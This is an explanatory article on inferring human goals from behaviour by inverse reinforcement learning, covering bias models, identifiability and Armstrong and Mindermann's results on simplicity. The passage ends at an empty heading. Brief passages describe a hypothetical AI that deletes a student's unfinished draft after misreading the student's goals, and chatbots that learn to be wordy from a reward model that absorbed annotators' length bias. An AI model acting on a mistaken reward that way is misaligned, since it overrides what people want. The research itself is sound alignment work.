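# Learned models of human bias that absorb the reward they are meant to explain

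## What does it mean to learn a person's biases from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a numerical goal, called a reward function, and an algorithm finds behaviour that scores well on it. Often, however, the engineer cannot write the goal down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, tasks with no obvious scoring rule. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

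People do not always act optimally, so an algorithm that infers their goals from behaviour needs a model of how they turn goals into actions, including the mistakes they make. Researchers can write this model by hand or have a neural network learn it from data. A learned model can fit almost anyone, but the same flexibility lets it represent part of what a person wants as a mistake while still predicting everything the person does.

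### The late paper

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people correctly infer at once that the student wanted to submit on time but underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. They don't conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. To reach the same conclusion, an algorithm has to distinguish some things that everyday language treats as one.

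The *reward function* describes what the student wants by assigning a number to each state or action, such as a large positive number for a submitted paper and a small negative one for each night without sleep. The *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that determines what the student does in each situation. With twenty days left and no draft, for example, the student might write with probability 0.3 and do something else with probability 0.7. Behaviour can reveal only the policy, so someone who watched the student for years would know the policy more exactly but would still not have seen the reward function.

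Between the two stands the *planner*. It takes a reward function and a description of the world (the possible states, the available actions and what each action is likely to lead to) and returns a policy. Writing r for the reward function, w for the description of the world, D for the planner and π for the policy:

π = D(w, r)

The student's planner, D, contains all of the student's rationality and bias. An ideal planner returns the policy with the highest expected total reward. The student's planner may do much the same calculation, except that it uses a writing speed at least twice the true one.

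An IRL algorithm observes π, usually takes w as known, and tries to infer r. To do so, it must assume something about D. A *bias model* is a planner, or the part of one that departs from ideal planning, that the system fits to represent the person's systematic mistakes. A *decomposition* of the observed policy is any pair of planner and reward function that together produce it. The late paper has more than one decomposition. As Shah and colleagues point out, the student may have underestimated the time required and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

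### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

A system could skip inferring rewards and biases and learn the policy directly, which is called imitation learning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) acknowledges that imitation works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble the old ones, as in highway driving. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) observes that when IRL is used for imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is the true one. The reward's accuracy matters a great deal when the purpose is to find out what somebody wants.

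One reason to learn a person's reward is to do better than the person. An assistant that copied the student perfectly would start the next paper a month early and miss that deadline too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2015 essay, *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, that a perfectly accurate model of behaviour leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Any improvement has to come from the model of the person's mistakes, because that model specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard and which to keep. If that model is wrong, the system will act on the error.

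The other reason is that people's circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics, where researchers have long estimated preferences from choices but don't call it IRL. Denmark taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate had varied so little that past purchases gave almost no direct evidence of what drivers would do if it were lower. By estimating drivers' preferences, economists could work out what they would buy at rates the country had never tried. The same survey describes the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Similarly, a helper who knows the student's goals (submit on time, sleep) can help with a grant application or a house move, even though neither looks anything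 like the paper.

### Mistakes as random noise

Most IRL algorithms allow for mistakes in a simple way. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s: the total reward the person can expect, with later rewards counting for less, if they take that action and act optimally ever after. A *Boltzmann-rational* person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)). Researchers usually add a coefficient β for how reliable the person is:

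P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. Suppose three actions have values 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1, the person takes the best action about 67 per cent of the time, the middling one 24 per cent and the worst 9 per cent. With β at 3 the best action rises to 95 per cent and the worst falls to about a quarter of one per cent. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows without limit the person becomes optimal. Mistakes happen, in other words, and costly ones are rare.

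Developers still widely use the formula to train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method applies Boltzmann rationality to two options, typically with a single fixed β for every annotator and every comparison. This amounts to assuming that people's errors are uniform random noise.

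Many human errors are nothing like that. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly. The formula describes a flawless calculation followed by an unsteady hand. Take the ratio of the probabilities of two actions, a and b, and the consequence is plain:

log [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

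Under this model, the action a person takes more often must have the higher value. The model therefore rules out mistakes that a person makes most of the time, and an algorithm that relies on it has to explain such mistakes in some other way.

The Boltzmann model handles a repeated error differently depending on whether the reward is fixed or inferred. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the reward is known and fixed, the model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's error as independent of the last. If the algorithm is inferring the reward, as in IRL, it can fit the four days better by concluding that the person likes route A. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman,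 2016) gives a more serious example, in which someone smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The best-studied systematic error of this kind is *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives immediate rewards disproportionate weight. In one version, which Evans and colleagues use, a reward delayed by d days counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way and is offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days values the offers at 100/31, about 3.23, and 110/32, about 3.44, and so prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 counts for its full value and the $110 counts for 110/2, or 55, so the person takes the $100. An optimal planner who discounts exponentially, by the same factor for each day of delay, never reverses like this, because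 the ratio between the discounted values of the two offers stays the same however far away they are.

Evans and colleagues showed how the difference affects inference. Their simulated agent moves through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café and some doughnut shops. In three outings, it goes to a doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model with only random noise leads to the inference that the agent prefers doughnuts. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because the agent may give in to doughnuts when its route takes it close to a shop. The probability is only modestly above one half, as one would expect from three outings.

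Other biases alter other parts of the calculation. A *myopic* planner looks only a few steps ahead, so it settles for a small reward nearby when a larger one lies beyond that range. An *overconfident* planner overestimates the probability of an action's most likely outcome. In the grid that Shah and colleagues use to illustrate these biases, every move has some chance of sending the agent sideways, yet the overconfident agent always takes the shortest path along the edge of a penalty area. An algorithm that assumed random noise would have reason to conclude that the agent does not much mind the penalty. The late student similarly has a false belief about what a day of writing achieves.

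The evidence on how badly the assumption of random noise does in practice is less settled than these examples suggest. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with a range of biases and found that treating them as noisily rational could leave an algorithm with a worse estimate of the reward than it had before it saw any behaviour. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that fitting β to people's choices, instead of assuming a value, improved inference even when the errors were systematic.

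The two findings are compatible. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so an algorithm that sets β too high becomes confident in the wrong reward. A lower β weakens every conclusion the algorithm draws from the person's behaviour. This is useful protection, but it doesn't correct the direction of the error, because under any positive β the algorithm still rates the doughnut shop the agent visits more often as the better option. Horter and colleagues refine the idea by lowering β only for comparisons in which a language model judges that the chosen answer probably reflects a cognitive bias. This also reduces the weight of suspect evidence, but it doesn't establish what the person would have chosen without the bias.

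### Assuming the bias or learning it

To correct the direction of the error, the system needs a planner with the right bias. Evans and colleagues wrote hyperbolic discounting into theirs by hand, and other researchers have done the same for attitudes to risk and for false beliefs about how the world works. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an algorithm with the right type of bias but somewhat wrong parameters still did better than one that assumed random noise.

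But someone has to choose the type, and a wrong choice can be worse than none. Suppose a designer explains the late paper by hyperbolic discounting. The student then appears to enjoy the nights of writing in the short term, and Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that therefore deletes the unfinished draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. A mismatch between the assumed planner and the one that produced the behaviour is called *misspecification*. Skalse and Abate doubt that it can ever be eliminated, because a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

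On the podcast AXRP in 2020, Rohin Shah recalled the original argument for learning the planner, which Shah no longer found persuasive. A superintelligent system would look like a maximiser of some utility function, so the task was to give it the right one. IRL was the natural method, but existing techniques assumed that humans were optimal, which they clearly are not. Specifying every human bias by hand seemed hard, so the idea was to use deep learning to find the biases. In the 2019 paper, the planner is a neural network that takes a map of the world and a reward function and returns a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network until its output matches what the person did. The same procedure can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the predicted behaviour matches the person's.

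Besides saving labour, a learned planner could capture biases that no psychologist has yet described, and Shah and colleagues expected that people might have such biases. Chan and colleagues were also surprised to find that a biased person can reveal more about their goals than a rational one, provided the algorithm has the correct model of the bias. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed, while a short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake if they want to go fast and stays in lane if they don't.

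### What stays open when the planner is known

Even a correct planner does not let behaviour fix the reward completely. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Under Boltzmann rationality the scale does show up in how often the person errs, but only if β is known, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same policy. Adding a constant to every reward also changes nothing in a task that never ends, and this is a special case of *reward shaping*, in which one picks any function Φ of the state and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ with

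R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Along any course of action the added terms cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so the choice between actions stays as it was. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determines the reward up to shaping and one further change, which shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action without altering its average. Skalse and Abate show that these ambiguities do no harm while the system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, though they can matter once the environment changes.

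A learned bias model adds a further problem, because the results above all assume the planner is known. When the planner is also unknown, behaviour alone cannot determine which reward and planner produced it. The candidate rewards may differ by far more than a scale factor or an added constant. For example, two students who act identically may have opposite preferences about whether to submit a paper early or late.

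## How can a bias model take in part of the person's goals?

A much simpler case than that of the two students shows how a bias model can take in part of the person's goals. It involves only one repeated choice and two unknown numbers. The figures are invented for illustration and don't come from an experiment.

### Cake at hand, fruit a few steps away

Every afternoon a person takes either a slice of cake from the plate beside them or a piece of fruit from a bowl a few steps away, too close for the walk itself to matter. Let D be how much more the person values cake than fruit (D now stands for a difference, no longer for the planner). It is positive for someone who would rather have cake and negative for someone who would rather have fruit. Let b be a pull towards whatever is at hand, regardless of its value. If the person is otherwise Boltzmann-rational, with β fixed at 1, then

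log [P(cake) / P(fruit)] = D + b

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing cake. On the right, D comes from the reward function and b is the entire bias model. Suppose the person takes cake 73 per cent of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So the behaviour establishes that

D + b = 1

and many pairs of numbers satisfy that equation:

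| D | b | The person | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | prefers cake and has no bias | serve cake |
| 0 | 1 | is indifferent and takes what is near | serve either |
| −1 | 2 | prefers fruit but gives in to nearby cake | serve fruit |

Every row predicts cake on 73 per cent of afternoons, so all fit the behaviour equally well. But a helper who believes the top row will do the opposite of one who believes the bottom row.

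### Watching for longer

It is natural to hope that a longer record would settle the matter. If the person takes cake on k afternoons out of n, the likelihood of the record is

L(D, b) = pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + b)))

The likelihood depends on D and b only through their sum, so adding any amount to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the likelihood unchanged. Plotted over all values of D and b, the likelihood forms a ridge of constant height along the line D + b = 1. More data make the ridge narrower, but D itself could still be any number. After 100 afternoons, 73 of them with cake, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the sum runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. After 10,000 afternoons in the same proportion, it runs from 0.95 to 1.04.

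Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the general point in terms of probability. The likelihood of a policy under a given reward is an average over the planners the person might have, weighted by how plausible each planner is, and it is undefined without those weights. For instance, we need to know how common a pull of 2 is to judge how surprising it is that someone who prefers fruit takes cake 73 per cent of the time. The record of afternoons doesn't contain that information.

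The same thing can happen when the person is learning as they go. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who keeps choosing among options with unknown chances of success and misperceives some outcomes at a fixed rate. It proves that an accurate user with the same starting beliefs and learning rule, but different options, would make choices with exactly the same probabilities. For example, someone who overlooks half of all successes, and whose options succeed 80 and 40 per cent of the time, acts just like an accurate user whose options succeed 40 and 20 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices, and who starts out thinking it 30 per cent likely that the user is the biased one, will still think so after a million choices. The proof covers only fixed misperceptions. It is still unknown whether watching choices is enough to identify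 confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence.

Observing a different choice could help separate D from b, which more observations of the same choice cannot do. If the person swaps the positions of the cake and the fruit, the pull favours fruit and the log-odds of choosing cake become D − b. The rows of the table then predict cake 73, 27 and 5 per cent of the time, and a few weeks of observation would distinguish these rates. This works only if the pull is equally strong in both arrangements. A more flexible bias model could allow different pulls towards nearby cake and nearby fruit, which would again leave more unknowns than equations.

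Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) meet both situations in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, where they fit the preferences and decision-making flaws of chatbots that play games about shared resources. One flaw has the same form as the pull towards cake. It adds a number b to the log-odds of whichever action the chatbot took in the previous round. That action varies from round to round while the preferences stay the same, so the data may make it possible to separate the flaw from the preferences. Other explanations are harder to tell apart. A low contribution to the common pot could reflect little concern for the other player, short-sighted planning or a heavy discount on future benefits, and Abels and colleagues note that these explanations "can trade off".

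### Training a planner and a reward together

In place of b, a system that learns biases has a neural network with thousands of weights, and in place of D it has a reward for every state. Shah and colleagues write the joint training of the two as

minimise over θ and R: Σᵢ loss(f(wᵢ, Rᵢ; θ), πᵢ)

Here f is the planner network, θ its weights, wᵢ the description of the i-th task, Rᵢ the reward inferred for that task and πᵢ the policy the person followed in it. The loss is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones. For the cake it equals −0.73 log p − 0.27 log(1 − p), and every row of the table reaches the minimum of about 0.58. The loss depends only on the predicted and observed policies, not on whether the planner or the reward was responsible for the prediction, so the correct division between them has no lower loss than an incorrect one that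 predicts the same policy.

In the cake example, one can work out where training stops. The slope of the loss is p − 0.73 with respect to both D and b. Gradient descent adjusts each number in proportion to its slope, so it moves both by the same amount at every step, and the gap between them never changes. Suppose the person's behaviour is the same in every run. If both numbers start at 0, training ends at D = 0.5 and b = 0.5. If D starts at 0 and b at 2, it ends at D = −0.5 and b = 1.5, and the system infers that the person prefers fruit. If both start at 0 but b learns nine times as fast, the result is D = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

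Neural networks have a similar property. *Get rich quick* (2024) analyses a small two-layer network with many equally good solutions, under idealised training with infinitely small steps. A quantity that depends on the starting weights and the layers' learning rates stays constant during training and restricts which solutions the network can reach.

Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss to discourage complicated solutions, also affects the split. A problem similar to the cake problem arises in *hybrid models*, where scientists add a neural network to a set of known equations to supply whatever the equations leave out. Richter and Kilbertus (2026) point out in *OrthoReg* that nothing in the basic set-up prevents the network from accounting for everything while the equations contribute zero. They also work through a case in which the equations alone could describe the system perfectly.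 With one penalty on the size of the equations' coefficients and another on the size of the network's output, both set to 0.1, their formula assigns 45 per cent of the true signal to the equations and 50 per cent to the network, leaving 5 per cent unexplained.

Shah and colleagues put a small penalty on the planner's weights and none on the reward. This does not necessarily favour explaining behaviour by goals, because small weights in the network need not mean small biases in the person. They relied mainly on initialization, training the planner to imitate an optimal agent before letting it adapt to the biased one.

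The flexibility of the reward relative to the planner also matters. In the same experiments, the reward was one number for each square of a grid and could not depend on the action taken, so only the planner could represent a habit that no such reward would produce. If the reward could have depended on actions, it could have represented a habit of turning left as a liking for left turns.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) found that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to the split in hybrid models. In a test on pressure readings from a real wind tunnel, models trained for prediction alone estimated the scientific parameter with more than thirty times the error of models trained by a method that favours simple networks, yet their prediction errors were only about 4 per cent larger. In a simulated pendulum test, the method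 that came closest to the true parameter made by far the worst predictions, with nearly five times the prediction error of ordinary training.

Human behaviour usually makes some explanations at least slightly more likely than others, but a small difference in likelihood may favour the wrong one. In an essay on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model with the right goal can easily do worse if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to that goal.

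### Absorption and its mirror image

*Absorption* is the error in which a fitted bias model accounts for behaviour that the person's goals produced. If the person really has D = 1 and b = 0, but training returns D = −1 and b = 2, the bias model has absorbed the person's liking for cake. The opposite error is for the inferred reward to include the person's bias. If the person really has D = −1 and b = 2, but training returns D = 1 and b = 0, the system records a weakness for nearby cake as a love of cake. Because the behaviour determines the sum D + b, any error in D comes with an equal and opposite error in b.

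The opposite error is typical of algorithms that allow only for random noise, as in the doughnut example. They have no b, so they must attribute any systematic bias to D. Steinhardt and Evans simulate this error with Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last. After six days of waiting, a model with only random noise assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model attributes the whole episode to noise, and the probability returns roughly to its initial value. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

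Adding a bias model addresses the error in which the learned reward absorbs the bias, but it also makes it possible for the bias model to absorb part of the reward. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, found a related error in psychology. Researchers often ask people to choose repeatedly between two options with unknown odds, then fit a model that can learn at different rates from good and bad news. The fitted rates suggest that people give extra weight to news that favours the option they chose. Godara fitted the same model to simulated learners who updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and the fitted rates showed the same bias. As evidence accumulates, an ideal learner adjusts less to each new outcome, so it seldom switches options. The fitted model's learning rates are constant over time, so it could reproduce the rare switching only if the rates were unequal.

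There, the bias model absorbed sound learning rather than a goal, but it did so for the same reason, because its bias parameters were the ones free to fit the pattern. When Godara analysed data from real participants, the unbiased learner described most of them best if the comparison penalised extra parameters. Without that penalty, the biased model described most of them best.

### Acting on the inferred reward

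The two errors lead a system to do different kinds of harm. Suppose it stops predicting the person's snack and starts serving one, choosing whichever the inferred reward favours. The table gives the average change in value per afternoon, compared with leaving the person to choose:

| The person really has | System infers D = 1 and serves cake | System infers D = −1 and serves fruit |
|---|---|---|
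| D = 1, b = 0 | +0.27 | −0.73 (absorption) |
| D = −1, b = 2 | −0.27 (mirror image) | +0.73 |

A person who values cake one unit more than fruit, and gets it 73 per cent of the time, loses 0.73 units per afternoon when the system serves only fruit. A person who values fruit one unit more, and chooses it 27 per cent of the time, loses 0.27 units when the system serves only cake. Absorption does more harm because it takes away something the person wanted and usually chose, whereas the mirror-image error makes a frequent mistake constant. Assuming a bias also has the larger potential gain, because correcting a real bias helps far more than preventing occasional mistakes. The figures treat the cake-lover's fruit days as mistakes, as the Boltzmann model does. If those days reflect a taste for variety, serving cake every day helps less.

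Absorption can also defeat a safeguard against overriding a person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides those preferences when it pushes the person into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function. A system that has wrongly inferred D = −1 and b = 2 would apply this test with the wrong reward, so it would classify leaving the cake on the table as manipulation and removing it as help.

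Chatbot developers have to avoid the same two errors. Annotators may unconsciously take longer answers to be better, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes, and a reward model trained on their choices then gives longer answers higher scores. Here the reward model absorbs the bias, the reverse of a bias model absorbing the reward, and a chatbot trained on that reward learns to be wordy. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes to fit a separate model to the length bias, and to train the reward model to agree with the annotators while staying as uncorrelated as possible with that model's predictions. But annotators sometimes choose a longer answer because they want the extra detail, and to that extent the correction treats a real preference as a bias.

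## Can more data or a preference for simple explanations separate goals from biases?

To set practical obstacles aside, Christiano's 2015 essay on goal inference considers a researcher with unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, which is a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The researcher only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem* and wrote that it "remains wide open".

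The table contains everything a longer record could add, including what the student would do before every future deadline and which snack the person would take from any arrangement of plates. But no entry is labelled as a mistake. Machine learning normally improves a model by reducing its prediction errors, and here there are none left to reduce. Christiano expected a model of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive science might not help either, because a principled account of what the brain optimises would probably arrive at reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

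Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. The exception does not cover tasks such as designing a city or running a company. So far the argument is only that the problem is hard, and a cleverer method might solve it. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved, in a paper at the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference, that no method can separate goals from biases using behaviour alone.

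### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann also give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy. Here p denotes the planner, not a probability, and the notation omits the description of the world, which stays fixed. A planner can be any function from rewards to policies, and a decomposition of the policy π is a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. The policies here are deterministic, which simplifies the notation without affecting the argument.

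**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It rules out only the planners that cannot produce π from any reward. Every other planner remains possible, which is the second half of the theorem.

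More data cannot help, and *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of how often a helper must fail. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities but call for different actions. For example, the person being watched could be the cake-lover with no bias in one world and the fruit-lover who gives in to nearby cake in the other. A helper that chooses the action that is right in the first world with probability q is right with probability at most 1 − q in the second, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. However long the helper watches, it has no better guarantee of being right than a coin toss.

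Swapping the plates doesn't separate the goal from the bias either, because Theorem 1 doesn't require the pull towards nearby food to stay the same. Every new situation adds both an observation and another way for the planner to depart from rationality.

### Three absurd decompositions

The planner in the proof is one of three that Armstrong and Mindermann use to construct what they call *degenerate* decompositions. Suppose a person takes cake from Monday to Saturday and fruit on Sunday. Each of the following pairs reproduces the routine exactly:

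| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the routine whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person wants exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person dislikes everything they do |

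On Monday, for example, the greedy planner compares 1 for cake with 0 for fruit and takes the cake. The anti-greedy planner compares −1 with 0, picks the lower number and also takes the cake.

The indifferent pair is the extreme case of absorption, since the bias model accounts for all of the behaviour and leaves the reward empty. The greedy pair is the extreme case of the opposite error, in which every habit and slip counts as a wish. Economists have a version of the greedy pair for random behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits the choices perfectly. For the person who takes cake on 73 per cent of afternoons, this gives a reward of −0.31 for cake and −1.31 for fruit. The difference is 1, the same as for the cake-lover with no bias.

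A helper that adopted the indifferent pair would have no reason to choose one action over another. With the greedy pair, it would keep the person to the routine, and with the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop whatever the person was about to do.

### How much a helper could lose

*Regret* measures the cost of acting on the wrong reward. It is the value that the best policy would earn under the person's true reward, minus the value that the helper's policy earns. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a lower bound on regret for a robot whose reward signal may be wrong in any way whatever. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a helper that knows nothing about the planner. If π is now the helper's own policy, then

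max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

The proof takes the reward R with the widest gap between the best attainable value, M, and the worst, m, and pairs it with its reverse, −R. If the helper's policy earns v under R, its regret is M − v. Under −R, the best attainable value is −m and the same policy earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is at least half of that.

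Suppose one snack is worth a unit more than the other, but the helper doesn't know which. If it always serves cake, it may lose a full unit each afternoon. If it alternates, it loses half a unit on average whichever snack the person prefers. Hedging can therefore halve the worst-case loss, and the theorem rules out any better guarantee. But the theorem covers only the worst case across all the reward functions it considers, including absurd ones, so it doesn't give the probability that a helper will do badly.

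Limiting the number of states with a false reward does not necessarily solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds in which the observed reward is false in at most two states. A robot that knows this and tries to maximise the true reward can still settle permanently in the state where the true reward is lowest, because it cannot tell which observed rewards are false.

In comments published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that the regret bound was hardly new. The reviewer advised them to emphasize their other result, which concerns simplicity.

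### Choosing the simplest explanation

Without assumptions, prediction is impossible too, because any future is compatible with any past. Scientists handle this by preferring simple theories (Occam's razor), and machine learning does something similar when it penalises complicated models. The same preference might seem to rule out absurd ways of splitting behaviour into goals and biases.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A simplicity prior then halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit it needs. Every decomposition into a planner and a reward contains the person's entire behaviour, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The indifferent planner is therefore at no disadvantage for having to contain that behaviour.

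The argument starts from any decomposition (p, R) of the observed policy. A short program runs p on R and obtains π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs:

- For the indifferent pair, wrap π in a planner that disregards its input, and attach a reward of zero.
- For the greedy pair, write a reward that compares each action with the one π would take and returns 1 or 0, and attach the instruction to pick the highest.
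- For the anti-greedy pair, do the same and put a minus sign in front of both parts.

If the instructions never take more than c bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every decomposition, including the simplest one, so each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum (Proposition 7). If the simplest decomposition of someone's behaviour took a million bits and the instructions took 200, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,200 bits.

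Proposition 8 concerns reversal. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the reward before using it, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R), and describing it takes little more than two extra minus signs. For example, the student wants to submit on time but underestimates the work. A counterpart who wants to submit late, underestimates the work just as badly, and plans as though they wanted to submit on time would miss the deadline by the same number of days.

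### How much depends on the constant

Both propositions depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true decomposition has a one-character code and everything else is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if the conversions above, including the reversal, never add more than c bits to a description. The two propositions follow almost immediately for any such language. The substantive claim is that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c, which is plausible because picking the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison.

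But a c that is small compared with a million bits can still have a large effect under a simplicity prior. If reversing a pair adds 10 bits, the prior makes the original 1,024 times as probable as the reversed version, and at 20 bits the ratio is about a million. The same reviewer complained that the constant in the submitted version could be large and had no upper bound. Proposition 8 bounds the gap between a reward and its opposite, but it doesn't show that a simplicity prior would give them similar probabilities.

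The same argument applies to physics, where anyone can rewrite a theory with two reversals that cancel, yet Occam's razor still serves physicists well. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a variant that makes identical predictions. No observation will ever change the relative probability of the two, but this doesn't matter to a physicist because both predict equally well. It does matter to a helper, because two decompositions may agree on every prediction and still disagree about the reward the helper intends to act on.

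### Is the sensible decomposition more complicated?

Propositions 7 and 8 show that the absurd decompositions are close to the minimum complexity, but not how complex the sensible one is. If the sensible one were the simplest, even by a little, a simplicity prior might favour it. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that any decomposition people would find reasonable is well above the minimum. They call this claim a conjecture and describe their case for it as mostly qualitative.

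Part of the case is that a reasonable decomposition contains much detail about biases. In a well-known experiment on *anchoring*, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A full planner would have to specify how large this effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition would let one calculate how far the person falls short of their own goals in every situation. The indifferent and greedy pairs contain no such detail because this shortfall is zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour without finding one.

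These considerations show that a reasonable decomposition is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program that produces the behaviour, which is what the conjecture requires. If the brain works roughly by planning towards goals, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain something close to the true planner and reward, and compute the behaviour by running the planner on the reward. An indifferent planner built from that program would contain the reasonable decomposition plus a wrapper, so it would be longer than the decomposition alone.

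The conjecture's defenders can answer that if this were so, some short procedure would recover a person's biases from their behaviour, and nobody has found one. That evidence is not strong, since nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it can't be measured directly. In the submitted version, the claim was a formal assumption behind a theorem. The reviewer at first called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found it convincing after reading the response. The published paper presents it as a conjecture.

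*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes that human values are irreducibly complex, a premise that often accompanies the conjecture. Somebody who sees Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. If a few values generate many others in this way, the reward function could be much shorter than a list of everything a person cares about. But the planner would still have to include the person's biases. The inference also assumes that Miriam chooses sensible means to her ends, which is itself a claim about her planner.

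### Other kinds of simplicity

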